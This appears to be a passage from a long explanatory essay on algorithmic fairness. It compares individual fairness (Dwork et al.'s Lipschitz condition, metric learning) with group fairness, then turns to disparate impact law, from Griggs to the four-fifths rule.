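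The second example is the *self-fulfilling prophecy* from the list of evils, in which a vendor's bad choices give the group a bad track record. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version, in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Feldman and colleagues answer that the test should compare hires, not interviews. That works for the milder version. If a firm interviews 20 of 100 applicants from each group and hires 10 from one and 2 from the other, the hiring rates show the disparity. It doesn't work when the bad choices are the final decisions, as with the bank that reached parity by drawing lots in one group. Comparing repayment among approved applicants would reveal a difference, but only after loans had gone bad, and the bank could present the same figures as proof that the group is a poor risk.

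In *subset targeting*, a vendor treats the protected group equally as a whole but singles out some of its members. An advertiser might show a product to members of the group who are likely to want it, and to an equal share of other people who almost certainly don't. Exposure is equal, but nearly everyone who clicks belongs to the protected group. In a more troubling case from Dwork et al., the protected group is people with HIV, 10% of whom have AIDS. A classifier puts everyone with AIDS in category B, along with 10% of people without HIV. Parity holds for people with HIV, but an advertiser that turns away category B excludes everyone with AIDS and only a tenth of its HIV-negative customers.

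Feldman and colleagues call this a version of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within its parts, and they recommend testing the right subgroup. This is the best of their three answers, since a test on people with AIDS would find the problem. But somebody has to think of the subgroup and have data on it. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, count 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin in a typical survey. These three attributes alone give 840 combinations, many of them probably too small to measure.

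### The earthmover theorem

A Lipschitz classifier avoids all three problems if its metric is right. Whether it also gives groups equal outcomes depends on how far apart the groups are under that metric.

To see why, match each member of the protected group with someone outside it. The Lipschitz condition limits the difference in chances within each pair to the distance between the two people. The average chances of the two groups can therefore differ by no more than the average distance within the pairs. This holds however one does the matching, so the best matching gives the tightest limit. (If the groups differ in size, each protected person can have fractions of several partners.)

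The average distance under the best matching is the *earthmover distance*. The name comes from imagining each group as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

Dwork and colleagues prove that this limit is exact under total variation, provided that no two people are more than 1 apart and that the metric obeys the triangle inequality (going through a third person is never a shortcut). The largest parity gap a Lipschitz classifier can have then equals the earthmover distance. Their proof writes the search for the most unequal Lipschitz classifier as a linear program. The dual of that program, a second linear program with the same optimal value, finds the way to move the earth with the least total work.

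The population from the insulting-advertisement example shows how large the gap between groups can be. Suppose it has 1,000 people, 100 of them in the protected group. The low-credit cluster contains 90 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Suppose also that people in the same cluster are at distance 0 and the clusters are 0.5 apart. To match the other group's distribution, 80% of the protected group would have to move from the low cluster to the high cluster, so the gap can be at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A bank reaches this limit if it shows its better loan offer to everyone in the high cluster and, by lottery, to half of the low cluster. Then 55% of the protected group and 95% of everyone else see the offer. If the clusters were 0.1 apart, the gap could be at most 8 points.

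Distances must stay below 1 because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If the clusters were 3 apart, the earthmover distance would be 2.4, but the largest possible gap between the groups would be 0.8.

A small gap in percentage points can still mean a large ratio between the groups' rates. If the clusters are only 0.05 apart, a Lipschitz classifier can have a gap of no more than 4 points. But the bank could show the offer to 5% of the high cluster and nobody in the low cluster, so that 0.5% of the protected group and 4.5% of everyone else see it. The protected group's rate is then about a ninth of the others' rate, far below the 80% in the four-fifths rule. The log-ratio distance prevents this by keeping the ratio at 0.96 or above when the clusters are 0.05 apart. It also reduces the largest possible gap, from 40 points to about 20 when the clusters are 0.5 apart. The earthmover distance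 is still an upper limit on the gap under this distance, but Dwork et al. (2012) left open what the exact limit is.

### Fair affirmative action

When the groups are far apart, the Lipschitz condition does not guarantee equal outcomes, but parity can be added as an extra constraint. In the two-cluster population, the protected group is mostly in the low cluster and everyone else is mostly in the high one, so the two groups' averages can be equal only if both clusters get the same chance. Parity therefore requires giving everyone the same lottery, whatever their credit.

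Dwork and colleagues therefore keep parity but apply the Lipschitz condition only within each group. They call this two-step approach "fair affirmative action".

1. Each protected person gets a lottery over stand-ins from outside the group. The lotteries must together cover the outside population evenly, must satisfy the Lipschitz condition among protected people, and must keep the average distance between people and their stand-ins as small as possible.
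2. The linear program then runs on the outside population alone, with a loss function that also counts the vendor's losses on the protected people whom each person stands in for. Each protected person gets the outcome lottery of their stand-in.

Suppose the bank wants to show the better offer to the high cluster and the modest offer to the low cluster. In step 1, the ten protected people in the high cluster get stand-ins from the high cluster. The other 90 are all at distance 0 from each other, so they must get the same lottery, with a 1 in 9 chance of a stand-in from the low cluster and an 8 in 9 chance of one from the high cluster. Step 2 then produces the last row of the table.

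| Rule | Low cluster, not protected | Low cluster, protected | High cluster | Protected group overall | Everyone else overall | People shown the wrong offer, in the bank's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz condition alone | 50% | 50% | 100% | 55% | 95% | 9% |
| Lipschitz condition and parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Fair affirmative action | 50% | 94% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 13% |

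The drawback of the last row is the gap between its first two figures. Two people with the same credit, at distance 0 from each other, have chances of 50% and 94% because one of them belongs to the protected group. For each protected person, there is a largest amount by which the method breaks the Lipschitz condition with anybody outside the group. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average of these amounts is at most the average distance moved in step 1. In this example both averages are 0.4, so the violation is as large as the theorem allows.

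The method is still better than dropping the comparisons between groups and requiring parity. That would let a hostile vendor give the protected group's share of good offers to the group's least creditworthy members, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. Because step 1 looks for nearby stand-ins, the strongest protected applicants get strong stand-ins. The vendor can also leave protected people out of the loss function, for example because it has done no market research on them, and so give up all control over how they are treated.

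Dwork and colleagues also mention changing the metric itself. On one view of affirmative action, test scores and credit records understate the potential of people who have had fewer opportunities. On this view, the strongest people in the protected group should count as similar to the strongest people outside it, even if their records look worse. Adjusting the metric this way brings the groups close together, and the Lipschitz condition then produces parity with no extra constraint.

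### Are the measurements right?

Changing the metric is legitimate only if the original one was wrong. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, who had all worked on the disparate impact paper with Feldman, built a theory around this point in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the *construct space*) from the recorded features (the *observed space*). A college might care about perseverance, for example, but have only a questionnaire meant to measure it. Because nobody can see the construct space, any claim that a decision is fair rests on an assumption about it, and they consider two such assumptions.

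- "What you see is what you get": the recorded distances between people are nearly the true ones.
- "We're all equal": in the construct space, the earthmover distance between groups is close to zero. This can be a factual belief, or a decision to treat the groups as equal because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control.

If records accurately reflect people, treating similar records similarly guarantees that people who really are similar get similar decisions. If the groups also differ, equalising their outcomes gives some people worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group. If instead the groups are really alike and only their records differ, equalising outcomes guarantees that the process as a whole doesn't distort one group relative to another. Treating similar records similarly would then pass on the bias in the records.

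The proofs are a few lines long, and Friedler and colleagues say the definitions are their main contribution. Still, the theory explains the earthmover theorem neatly. Parity follows from the Lipschitz condition when the metric is right and the groups are close under it, which is when both assumptions hold. Friedler and colleagues place Dwork and colleagues in the first camp, because the true metric is unknowable unless the records are accurate or someone supplies the link between records and reality. That seems a little unfair, since Dwork and colleagues allow for an adjusted metric, but it fits anyone who calculates distances directly from the recorded features.

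The assumptions apply to recorded outcomes as well as features. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses the example of predicting whether offenders will reoffend. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be higher even if the true rates are equal. Because nobody observes the true rates, it is impossible to tell from the data which assumption is right.

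In practice, a gap between groups often reflects both real differences and biased measurement. Suppose one group scores 100 points lower on an admissions test on average, and that half of this gap is a real difference in preparation and half is bias in the test. Treating equal scores alike then puts the lower-scoring group at a 50-point disadvantage, while forcing the groups to have equal results puts the other group at the same disadvantage. Friedler and colleagues discuss a mixed case like this and find that both methods discriminate.

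### Binns's argument that the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, agrees that assumptions about the world are what matter, but denies that each family of criteria is tied to one assumption.

Binns's philosophical argument starts with the principles that seem to underlie individual and group fairness. Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, Aristotle's idea of treating like cases alike, and group fairness on egalitarianism. Binns concentrates on the version of egalitarianism that holds that people should not be worse off through bad luck. But consistency gives no guidance until someone decides which similarities matter, and egalitarianism can help to decide. If two applicants have the same exam score and one of them took the exam in a second language, an egalitarian might well judge that applicant more able.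 A similarity metric can include that judgement.

Binns also considers another reason for preferring individual fairness, that people deserve to be judged on their own circumstances and not on generalisations. He finds that this reason doesn't support individual fairness, because a classifier that satisfies it still generalises. The classifier treats everyone with the same features the same way, so in effect it puts people into very small groups. Someone who objects to generalisation should object to using machine learning for the decision at all.

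He then pairs the assumptions with criteria from each family:

| What explains the gap between groups | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal choices | Similarity metric with no adjustment | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Similarity metric adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

*Calibration* means that a predicted probability matches the actual frequency, so that 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. Equal calibration requires the predictions to match equally well in every group. In Binns's college example, if the admissions panel concludes that disadvantage costs one group 100 points on average, it can treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other, or it can require parity. Either way, an applicant from the other group may complain of losing a place to someone with a lower score, and the panel's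 reply is that the scores were not comparable. The conflict is between the rows of the table, and it can arise between two group criteria as easily as between a group criterion and an individual one.

Binns is right that individual fairness doesn't require anyone to accept the records as they are. His approach also handles the mixed case, where the panel can add 50 points and leave the other 50 alone. Neither parity nor the raw scores allow this partial correction.

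The pairing in the table is only approximate, though. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan, and a bank gives everyone in the first group a score of 60% and everyone in the second a score of 30%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a reliable borrower in the second group gets half the score of an equally reliable borrower in the first. Like individual fairness with an unadjusted metric, equal calibration allows differences between groups, but it doesn't require similar individuals to be treated similarly.

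A group's average disadvantage of 100 points is also hard to correct for in practice, because the disadvantage varies between applicants. Adding 100 points to every score in the group overcorrects for applicants who were disadvantaged less than average and undercorrects for those who were disadvantaged more. Parity is easier to use partly because it doesn't require estimating each applicant's disadvantage.

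Friedler and colleagues did not adopt Binns's view. In *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, their 2021 article for a wider audience, they wrote that group and individual notions of fairness "reflect fundamentally different underlying goals". The disagreement is partly about definitions. Their individual mechanism works on distances between records, so they would not count using a metric that adds 100 points for one group as individual fairness, whereas Binns would, as would Dwork and colleagues.

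### Replies from 2025 and 2026

The weight of formal arguments that the conflict is real also depends on how similarity is defined. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, consider adjusting a finished model's predictions until they no longer depend on group. If the original predictions did depend on group, the adjustment must treat the groups differently, so two people from different groups with the same features and the same original prediction get different results. These two people are at distance 0, so the Lipschitz condition fails for any Lipschitz constant. The argument is sound, except in the trivial case where everybody gets the same result. But it measures similarity by features other than the protected attribute, so it uses the unadjusted metric. It therefore proves only that parity conflicts with the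 upper-left cell of Binns's table, and Binns would agree.

Wu, Blume and Yeung take a position between the two. They call group fairness "latent affirmative action", because groups with different underlying rates can reach equal results only if some group gets an advantage, such as a different threshold. They think the damage to individual fairness may be unavoidable, but that whether it is acceptable could depend on whether the data are historically biased, and so on which row of the table applies.

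An experiment in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) shows that removing group differences from training data can make models do much better on group fairness but no better on individual fairness. The method divides a feature such as income into ranges chosen so that a person's range is independent of their group.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies whether a lottery that is fair to individuals can also achieve parity when people change their features to get a better decision. It gives each group its own distribution of random thresholds. Unless those distributions are the same, two people with identical features in different groups have different chances of a favorable decision. Fair affirmative action also drops the requirement to treat similar people in different groups similarly.

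The fullest defence of Binns, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), uses causal modelling. It proposes making decisions as if in a fictitious, normatively desired world, where the protected attribute has no unjust effect on anyone's features or outcomes. In that world, fairness to individuals and several group criteria all hold automatically, so the conflict disappears. To use the proposal, however, a bank has to estimate what each applicant's record would be in that world. The estimate depends on a causal model of how disadvantage affects people, and there are no records from the fictitious world to check it against.

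## Where would the similarity metric come from?

So far we have taken the distance d(x, y) between two people as given. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the availability of such a metric is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. The difficulty is partly the number of pairs and partly deciding how far apart each pair should be. If every pair is at distance 1, any decision rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition under total variation, and if every pair is at distance 0, everyone must get the same distribution over outcomes.

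### What Dwork and colleagues proposed

Ideally, the metric would reflect who is truly alike for the task. When that is unknown, Dwork and colleagues would accept the best approximation that society agrees on, as long as it is public and open to revision. They point out that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test scores, and they want these published. A credit score is only a partial example, though, because it ranks people from worse to better, and a metric over several attributes may not.

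They also mention AALIM, a project that helps cardiologists by finding earlier patients similar to the current one. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, doubts this would be much use, because a system built for diagnosis is unlikely to include judgments about fairness.

Dwork and colleagues expect machine learning to build much of the metric for comparisons within one group. Comparisons between groups need human insight, which they suggest incorporating through a known problem called *metric labelling*. The designer first builds a metric for people outside the protected group, then matches each protected person to someone outside the group in a way that fits what experts know. The designer then gives the protected person their match's distances to everyone else. For example, an admissions panel might match a protected applicant who scored 1250 at a school without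 test preparation to an applicant outside the group who scored 1400.

Expert knowledge is expensive, so Dwork et al. (2012) ask how many pairs of people a panel would have to compare to estimate every distance to within a constant factor. They leave the number open, but suggest that existing ways of compressing a table of distances would work if large errors were acceptable for some share of the pairs.

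### Asking a judge

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, turned the expert panel into a procedure. It relies on a *fairness arbiter*, a fair-minded person who knows the task well and can compare people but can't write down a formula. Some questions are easy for the arbiter, such as whether Ana is more like Ben or more like Cleo. Putting a number on the difference between Ana and Ben is hard, so the procedure asks for few numbers:

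1. Pick one person, say Ana, as the *representative*.
2. Sort everyone else by their distance from Ana, using only easy questions.
3. Ask for Ana's distance from the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers are within a chosen precision of each other, give everyone in between the same number. Otherwise, cut the list in half and repeat the step on each half.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from Ana.

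If Ben is 0.3 from Ana and Cleo is 0.5 from Ana, the estimate for Ben and Cleo is 0.2. By the triangle inequality, their true distance could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, so the estimate is never too large, apart from the rounding in step 3. A classifier that respects the estimated distances therefore also respects the true ones, but the vendor must treat Ben and Cleo more alike than the true metric requires. Using several representatives and keeping the largest estimate for each pair brings some estimates closer to the true distances. Ilvento proves that randomly chosen representatives work well if enough people have many close neighbours.

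With 1,000 applicants and a precision of 0.05, the sorting takes about 10,000 easy questions, and there are at most about 250 hard ones. At ten seconds each, the easy questions alone would take 28 hours for a single representative. The basic version also assumes one arbiter (or several who all agree) whose answers never change or contradict each other. A second version allows small errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

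A judge has an easier job if they only have to point out unfair decisions. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, imagine a regulator who recognises unfairness but can't define it. In each round, an algorithm sees k applicants, gives each a chance of selection, picks one and learns how well that choice turned out. The regulator then lists the pairs of applicants whose chances differed by more than the distance between them, without saying by how much. The algorithm has to learn both which applicants do well and which ones the regulator regards as similar.

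This relies on two strong assumptions. The expected payoff is a weighted sum of an applicant's features, and the metric is a *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the ordinary straight-line distance after reweighting and mixing the features in some fixed way. With m features, the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is then at most proportional to k²m² log(m/ε), however long the algorithm runs. The total shortfall against the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

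The constraint only compares applicants in the same round, so someone who applies on Monday has no claim to the same chance as a similar person who applied the previous Friday. Gillen and colleagues say that no algorithm could respect comparisons across rounds, with few violations, and still eventually perform as well as the best fair policy. The regulator also sees every applicant's chance of selection, whereas a real applicant sees only that they were refused and someone else wasn't. When decisions are random, that is little evidence that their chances were different.

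### Working with part of the metric

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, make no assumption about the metric's form. It may even depend on sensitive facts that the learner doesn't have. The learner then can't be certain of the distance between a pair outside its small sample of noisy distances, so the paper constrains only averages. The designer picks a collection of *comparison sets*, each a set of pairs of people. In every set, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by at most a small amount τ. They call this condition *metric multifairness*.

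The protection depends on the collection. Suppose the only comparison set is all pairs of one white and one black applicant, and white applicants have better credit on average. The average distance is then large, and a lender can refuse creditworthy black applicants along with everyone else in their group. A richer collection might include pairs of long-standing homeowners, one from each group, whose average distance is small. If that average is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.05, so at most a quarter of these pairs can differ by more than 0.2. (Predictions here run from −1 to 1.)

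The number of sampled distances grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so a million sets need roughly twice as many as a thousand. Kim and colleagues prove that any method with far fewer random samples must either break the condition or make nearly useless predictions. Checking a million sets for violations is still slow unless a learning algorithm can search the collection efficiently. Kim and colleagues did not test any of this on data.

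Even when the metric is fully known, there remains the problem of treating new applicants fairly, which Dwork and colleagues noted but did not solve. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) show that a classifier that is perfectly fair on a sample may mistreat a small group absent from that sample. They also show that requiring perfect fairness for the whole population can make an easy learning problem intractable.

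Rothblum and Yona's proof uses two metrics. The first puts everyone at distance 0 from one hidden counterpart who has the opposite true outcome, so any fair classifier is wrong half the time. The second puts everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, so a simple, perfectly accurate rule is fair. Standard cryptographic tools can disguise the metrics so that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. A learner that must always be fair therefore has to guess under both. Rothblum and Yona admit that these metrics are contrived.

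They relax the condition so that, for two people drawn at random, the probability that their treatment differs by more than the distance between them plus γ is at most α. This version does carry over from a large enough sample to the population, and they give efficient algorithms for linear and logistic regression. But the accuracy guarantee is weak. If α and γ are both 0.1, the algorithm is only guaranteed to do about as well as predictors whose own α and γ add up to 0.01.

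The relaxed condition also no longer protects individuals, only groups considerably larger than α. If α is 1%, a classifier can mistreat every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, because just under 1% of random pairs include at least one of them.

### Training a model to ignore certain differences

Researchers who study hiring discrimination sometimes send employers identical résumés under different names. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, build this kind of test into training. Their metric ignores differences along *sensitive directions*, which are ways two people's features can differ without mattering for the task. For each training example, the algorithm looks for an altered version that is close to the original under this metric but on which the model does badly, then trains the model on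 that version.

Yurochkin and colleagues first experimented with a classifier that rates words as positive or negative. A person's name should not affect the rating, but after ordinary training, typically white names scored on average 7.01 points higher than typically African-American names. Using sensitive directions derived from a list of New York baby names reduced the gap to 0.30, while accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. The gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" also fell, from 4.10 to 0.23, although neither sentence contains a name.

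They then used the 94 test names as the sensitive directions. The gap between names fell further, to 0.11, but the gap between the food sentences was 1.11, much worse than with the baby names. An expert's list can be so specific that the fairness doesn't extend beyond it.

The second experiment predicted whether people in US census data earn at least $50,000. The sensitive directions were gender, race and the combination of other features that best predicts gender, which covers proxies for gender. One measure of individual fairness was how often the prediction stayed the same when only "husband" was changed to "wife".

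| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for husband and wife | Gender gap in true positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 0.179 |
| Remove sensitive directions from the data first | 82.7% | 86.8% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 0.082 |
| Yurochkin and colleagues | 78.9% | 93.4% | 0.068 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and on everyone else. Their method did best on both fairness measures but lost four points of accuracy. *Adversarial debiasing*, which trains a model against a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the first model's outputs, more than halved the gender gap. But it treated husbands and wives differently more often than ordinary training did.

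The method is still a limited version of individual fairness. It compares each altered example with the original label, so it keeps any bias in the labels, and it detects unfairness only in the aggregate. Fleisher adds that a model trained to be insensitive to race or gender can't make the adjustments that affirmative action requires, so it lacks the "awareness" in the title of Dwork and colleagues' paper.

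*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) presents two methods for learning the similarity metric, which is then used in fair training. The methods can learn from human feedback or from hand-picked groups of similar examples, so people still decide who counts as similar.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't be the definition of fairness, because nearly all of the moral judgment goes into that decision. Suppose two colleges both want students who will succeed. One trains a system on past admissions that favoured white applicants. The system is accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because they usually have less access to test preparation. Both colleges treat race as a relevant difference, and each can satisfy the Lipschitz condition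 under its own metric. Deciding which college is fairer takes a judgment that the condition doesn't supply, as Binns said of consistency in general.

Fleisher considers the reply that a metric is useful for collecting moral judgments, and that the condition then identifies decisions that depart from them. This role is smaller than defining fairness, but close to the one Dwork and colleagues had in mind.

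The arbiters' judgments may be biased. Averaging over many arbiters reduces random errors but not shared ones. If a hundred arbiters all put applicants returning from parental leave 0.1 too far from everyone else, the average is 0.1 too far as well. Ilvento's arbiter is free of explicit bias but may still have implicit bias. Existing metrics may also be biased, and Kim and colleagues warn that credit scores may encode past discrimination.

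Fleisher proposes using group criteria alongside individual fairness, as Binns also recommends, because group criteria can reveal biases that show up only in aggregate. This seems right, though a gap between groups doesn't show whether the metric is biased or the groups really differ.

Fleisher also argues that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies the condition, and so does a system that predicts reoffending and then raises everyone's risk score by the same arbitrary amount. One could reply that these cases are wrong but not *unfair*, but Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant could sensibly call the decision unfair. A better reply to Fleisher is that the vendor's loss function would normally rule out such decisions, but this fails when the vendor gains from being harsh.

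The last objection is that some values have no common measure. Suppose Bridget and Claire both have a 3.8 grade average and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't choose between them. Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. She is clearly a better candidate than before, but the committee still can't choose. Fleisher concludes that no metric fits, because Bridget would have to be exactly as far from the ideal applicant as both versions of Claire, and the two versions are at different distances.

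Being unable to choose between two applicants doesn't imply that they are equally far from the ideal. A metric measures differences and doesn't have to rank anyone, so it can put Bridget some way from Claire and the two versions of Claire very close together. But someone still has to say how far apart a volunteer and a science prizewinner are in SAT points, and if the values have no common measure, there may be no right answer.

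Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argued in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (2025) that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of unfairness. The Lipschitz condition meets this requirement because the evidence of a violation is two people, their chances and the distance between them, though the vendor would dispute the distance.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

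Agreement on the metric doesn't make a whole system fair. Dwork and Ilvento showed that competing advertisers can each satisfy the condition but together violate it, and they found the same problem among colleges that use the same metric. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and each of five colleges independently admits one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.1. Every college is fair, but the students' chances of getting in somewhere are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 points. With fifty colleges the gap nearly vanishes, because both students are almost certain to get in. Even a small fair system stays fair when a fair college joins it, if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of a place and the new college admits everyone with probability at least ½.

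The order in which candidates are considered matters too. If a firm considers equally good candidates one at a time, hires each with probability ½ and stops at the first hire, the first candidate has a 50% chance and the fifth has 3%. People with friends at the firm may hear about the job early and so be considered first. Putting the candidates in random order fixes this if the firm knows how many there are. Dwork and Ilvento prove that if the firm doesn't know, and the order can be arbitrary, no fair method exists for choosing a fixed number of people when each must be accepted or rejected on arrival.

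Quotas can make individual fairness impossible even with full information. Suppose a college must fill half of its 100 places from a group of 50 applicants, and the other 250 applicants have the same range of ability. Everyone in the small group gets in, but only a fifth of the others do, even though some of them are at distance 0 from someone in the small group.

Group criteria can also fail when people apply more than once. If half of one group has a 100% chance of approval and half has 50%, while everyone in another group has 75%, the groups' average approval rates are equal for a single application. After two independent applications, the average chance of at least one approval is 87.5% in the first group and 93.75% in the second.

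Some systems combine decisions that need different metrics. A student may need both a place and financial aid to attend a college, and the metrics for academic merit and financial need are different. Someone then has to choose a third metric for whether the student can attend, and work out how the first two relate to it.

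## What is disparate impact in law, and how much of it does the four-fifths ratio capture?

Feldman and colleagues did not need a similarity metric because they took their standard, the four-fifths rule, from US employment law. But in law, that ratio is only one kind of evidence of disparate impact. In December 2026, the federal agency that enforced the rule voted to drop it.

### Griggs and the three steps

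Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test before it would hire or transfer them into certain jobs. Black employees sued. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the employees in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both kept out black workers at much higher rates than white workers. The Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

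The Court did not set a threshold. It cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina but only 12% of black men had finished high school. It also cited a finding by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that 58% of white and 6% of black test-takers in another case had passed a similar set of tests. Neither comparison was about Duke Power's own applicants.

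In 1989 the Court made these cases harder to win, and Congress partly reversed that ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII as a sequence of three steps:

1. The workers show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
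3. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt another practice that would meet its needs with less disparate impact.

Suppose a warehouse firm tests 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 pass in group a but only 30 in group b. The rejected applicants challenge the test because of this gap. The firm uses its records to show that people with higher scores do the work better. The applicants then find a shorter test that predicts the work just as well, which 55 people from group a and 40 from group b would pass. The shorter test would also fail the four-fifths rule (40/55 is 0.73). But if the firm refuses to switch, it can still lose, because the alternative only has to have less impact than the original.

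The word "particular" in the first step means that plaintiffs must connect the gap to a specific practice, such as a test, an interview or a diploma requirement. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite and most of the staff in other jobs were white. The Court refused to treat that imbalance as proof, because it didn't show what the company had done to cause it. Congress left this part of the ruling in place.

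### Section 4(D)

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor adopted in 1978 to replace two conflicting sets of federal rules. Under Section 4(D), if a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants whom the employer selects) is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the gap "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. The agencies generally will not regard a smaller gap as evidence.

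Most of the rest of section 4(D) lists exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged people of one race or sex from applying. A larger gap may not count if the differences are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant", or if a special recruiting drive has made the group's applicants untypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the test's results for other employers who used it in similar circumstances. If an employer has kept no records and employs fewer members of a group than the group's share of the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

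The EEOC's regulations use the word "generally" twice in stating the four-fifths rule, so the rule allows exceptions. Officials use the ratio as a guide when deciding which employers to pursue, but courts decide for themselves whether a gap amounts to disparate impact.

An employer whose test has adverse impact must *validate* it by producing evidence that the test predicts job performance, samples the work itself or measures a trait that the job requires. As part of the validation, the employer should look for alternatives that are about equally valid and have less impact. The Guidelines therefore cover all three legal steps, and the four-fifths ratio belongs to the first.

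### What Definition 1.1 leaves out

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact, and then adopt one, because an algorithm needs it. In their Definition 1.1, G = 1 is the majority group and G = 0 the other, and a data set has disparate impact if

Pr(D = yes | G = 0) / Pr(D = yes | G = 1) ≤ 0.8

Feldman et al. (2015) note in a footnote that their definition uses only the data set at hand and does not account for statistical significance. It therefore leaves out broader samples, such as the census figures in *Griggs*.

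A test of statistical significance calculates how often the gap between the groups would be at least as large as the real one if an employer handed out the same number of jobs by a lottery that ignored group membership.

| Selected from group b | Selected from group a | Ratio | Chance of so large a gap in a lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 40 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.67 | about 3% |
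| 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | less than one in a billion |

The first row has disparate impact under Definition 1.1, but it is not evidence of bias. With five jobs and two groups of ten, 3 to 2 is the closest the employer can get to an even split. A fair lottery would give group b two jobs or fewer half the time, and each of those results would count as disparate impact under the definition. Section 4(D) allows for this. The second row has the same ratio with twenty times as many people, so chance is a poor explanation there.

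In the third row, the ratio passes the four-fifths threshold, but the difference in selection rates is statistically significant. If group b had been selected at group a's rate, 500 more of its members would have got jobs. Under section 4(D), the agencies could treat this as adverse impact if they also judged the difference practically significant, a term the section does not define. Definition 1.1 has no such exception.

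One advantage of the ratio over a significance test is that it doesn't depend on sample size. An automated system that makes millions of decisions will produce statistically significant gaps almost everywhere, including gaps of a tenth of a percentage point that few people would call discrimination. Feldman and colleagues' first omission therefore matters little for large data sets, where the ratio summarizes the size of the gap reasonably well. The ratio is much less useful for a firm with twenty applicants.

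The definition also changes which groups are compared. Section 4(D) compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while Feldman and colleagues compare each group with a designated default group, usually the majority. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the default group, 65% of a second group and 45% of a third. Compared with the default group, the third group's ratio is 0.90, so the data set passes. Under section 4(D), the third group's ratio is 0.69 and the default group's is 0.77, so both fall below four-fifths. Feldman and colleagues say that their pairwise comparison reflects "the current binary nature of legal thought on discrimination". But the Court said in Griggs that Title VII protects any group, "minority or majority", and under Definition 1.1 the majority group can never suffer disparate impact.

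The ratio also depends on which decision is measured. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982, 54% of the black candidates for promotion in a state agency passed a written exam, compared with 80% of the white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of all the white candidates, so the final ratio was about 1.7. The Court held that black employees who had failed the exam could still sue over it. But under section 4(C) of the Guidelines, federal agencies look first at the result of the whole process, so they would usually have taken no action against the state. Applying Definition 1.1 to the same records would show disparate impact in the exam results but not in the promotions.

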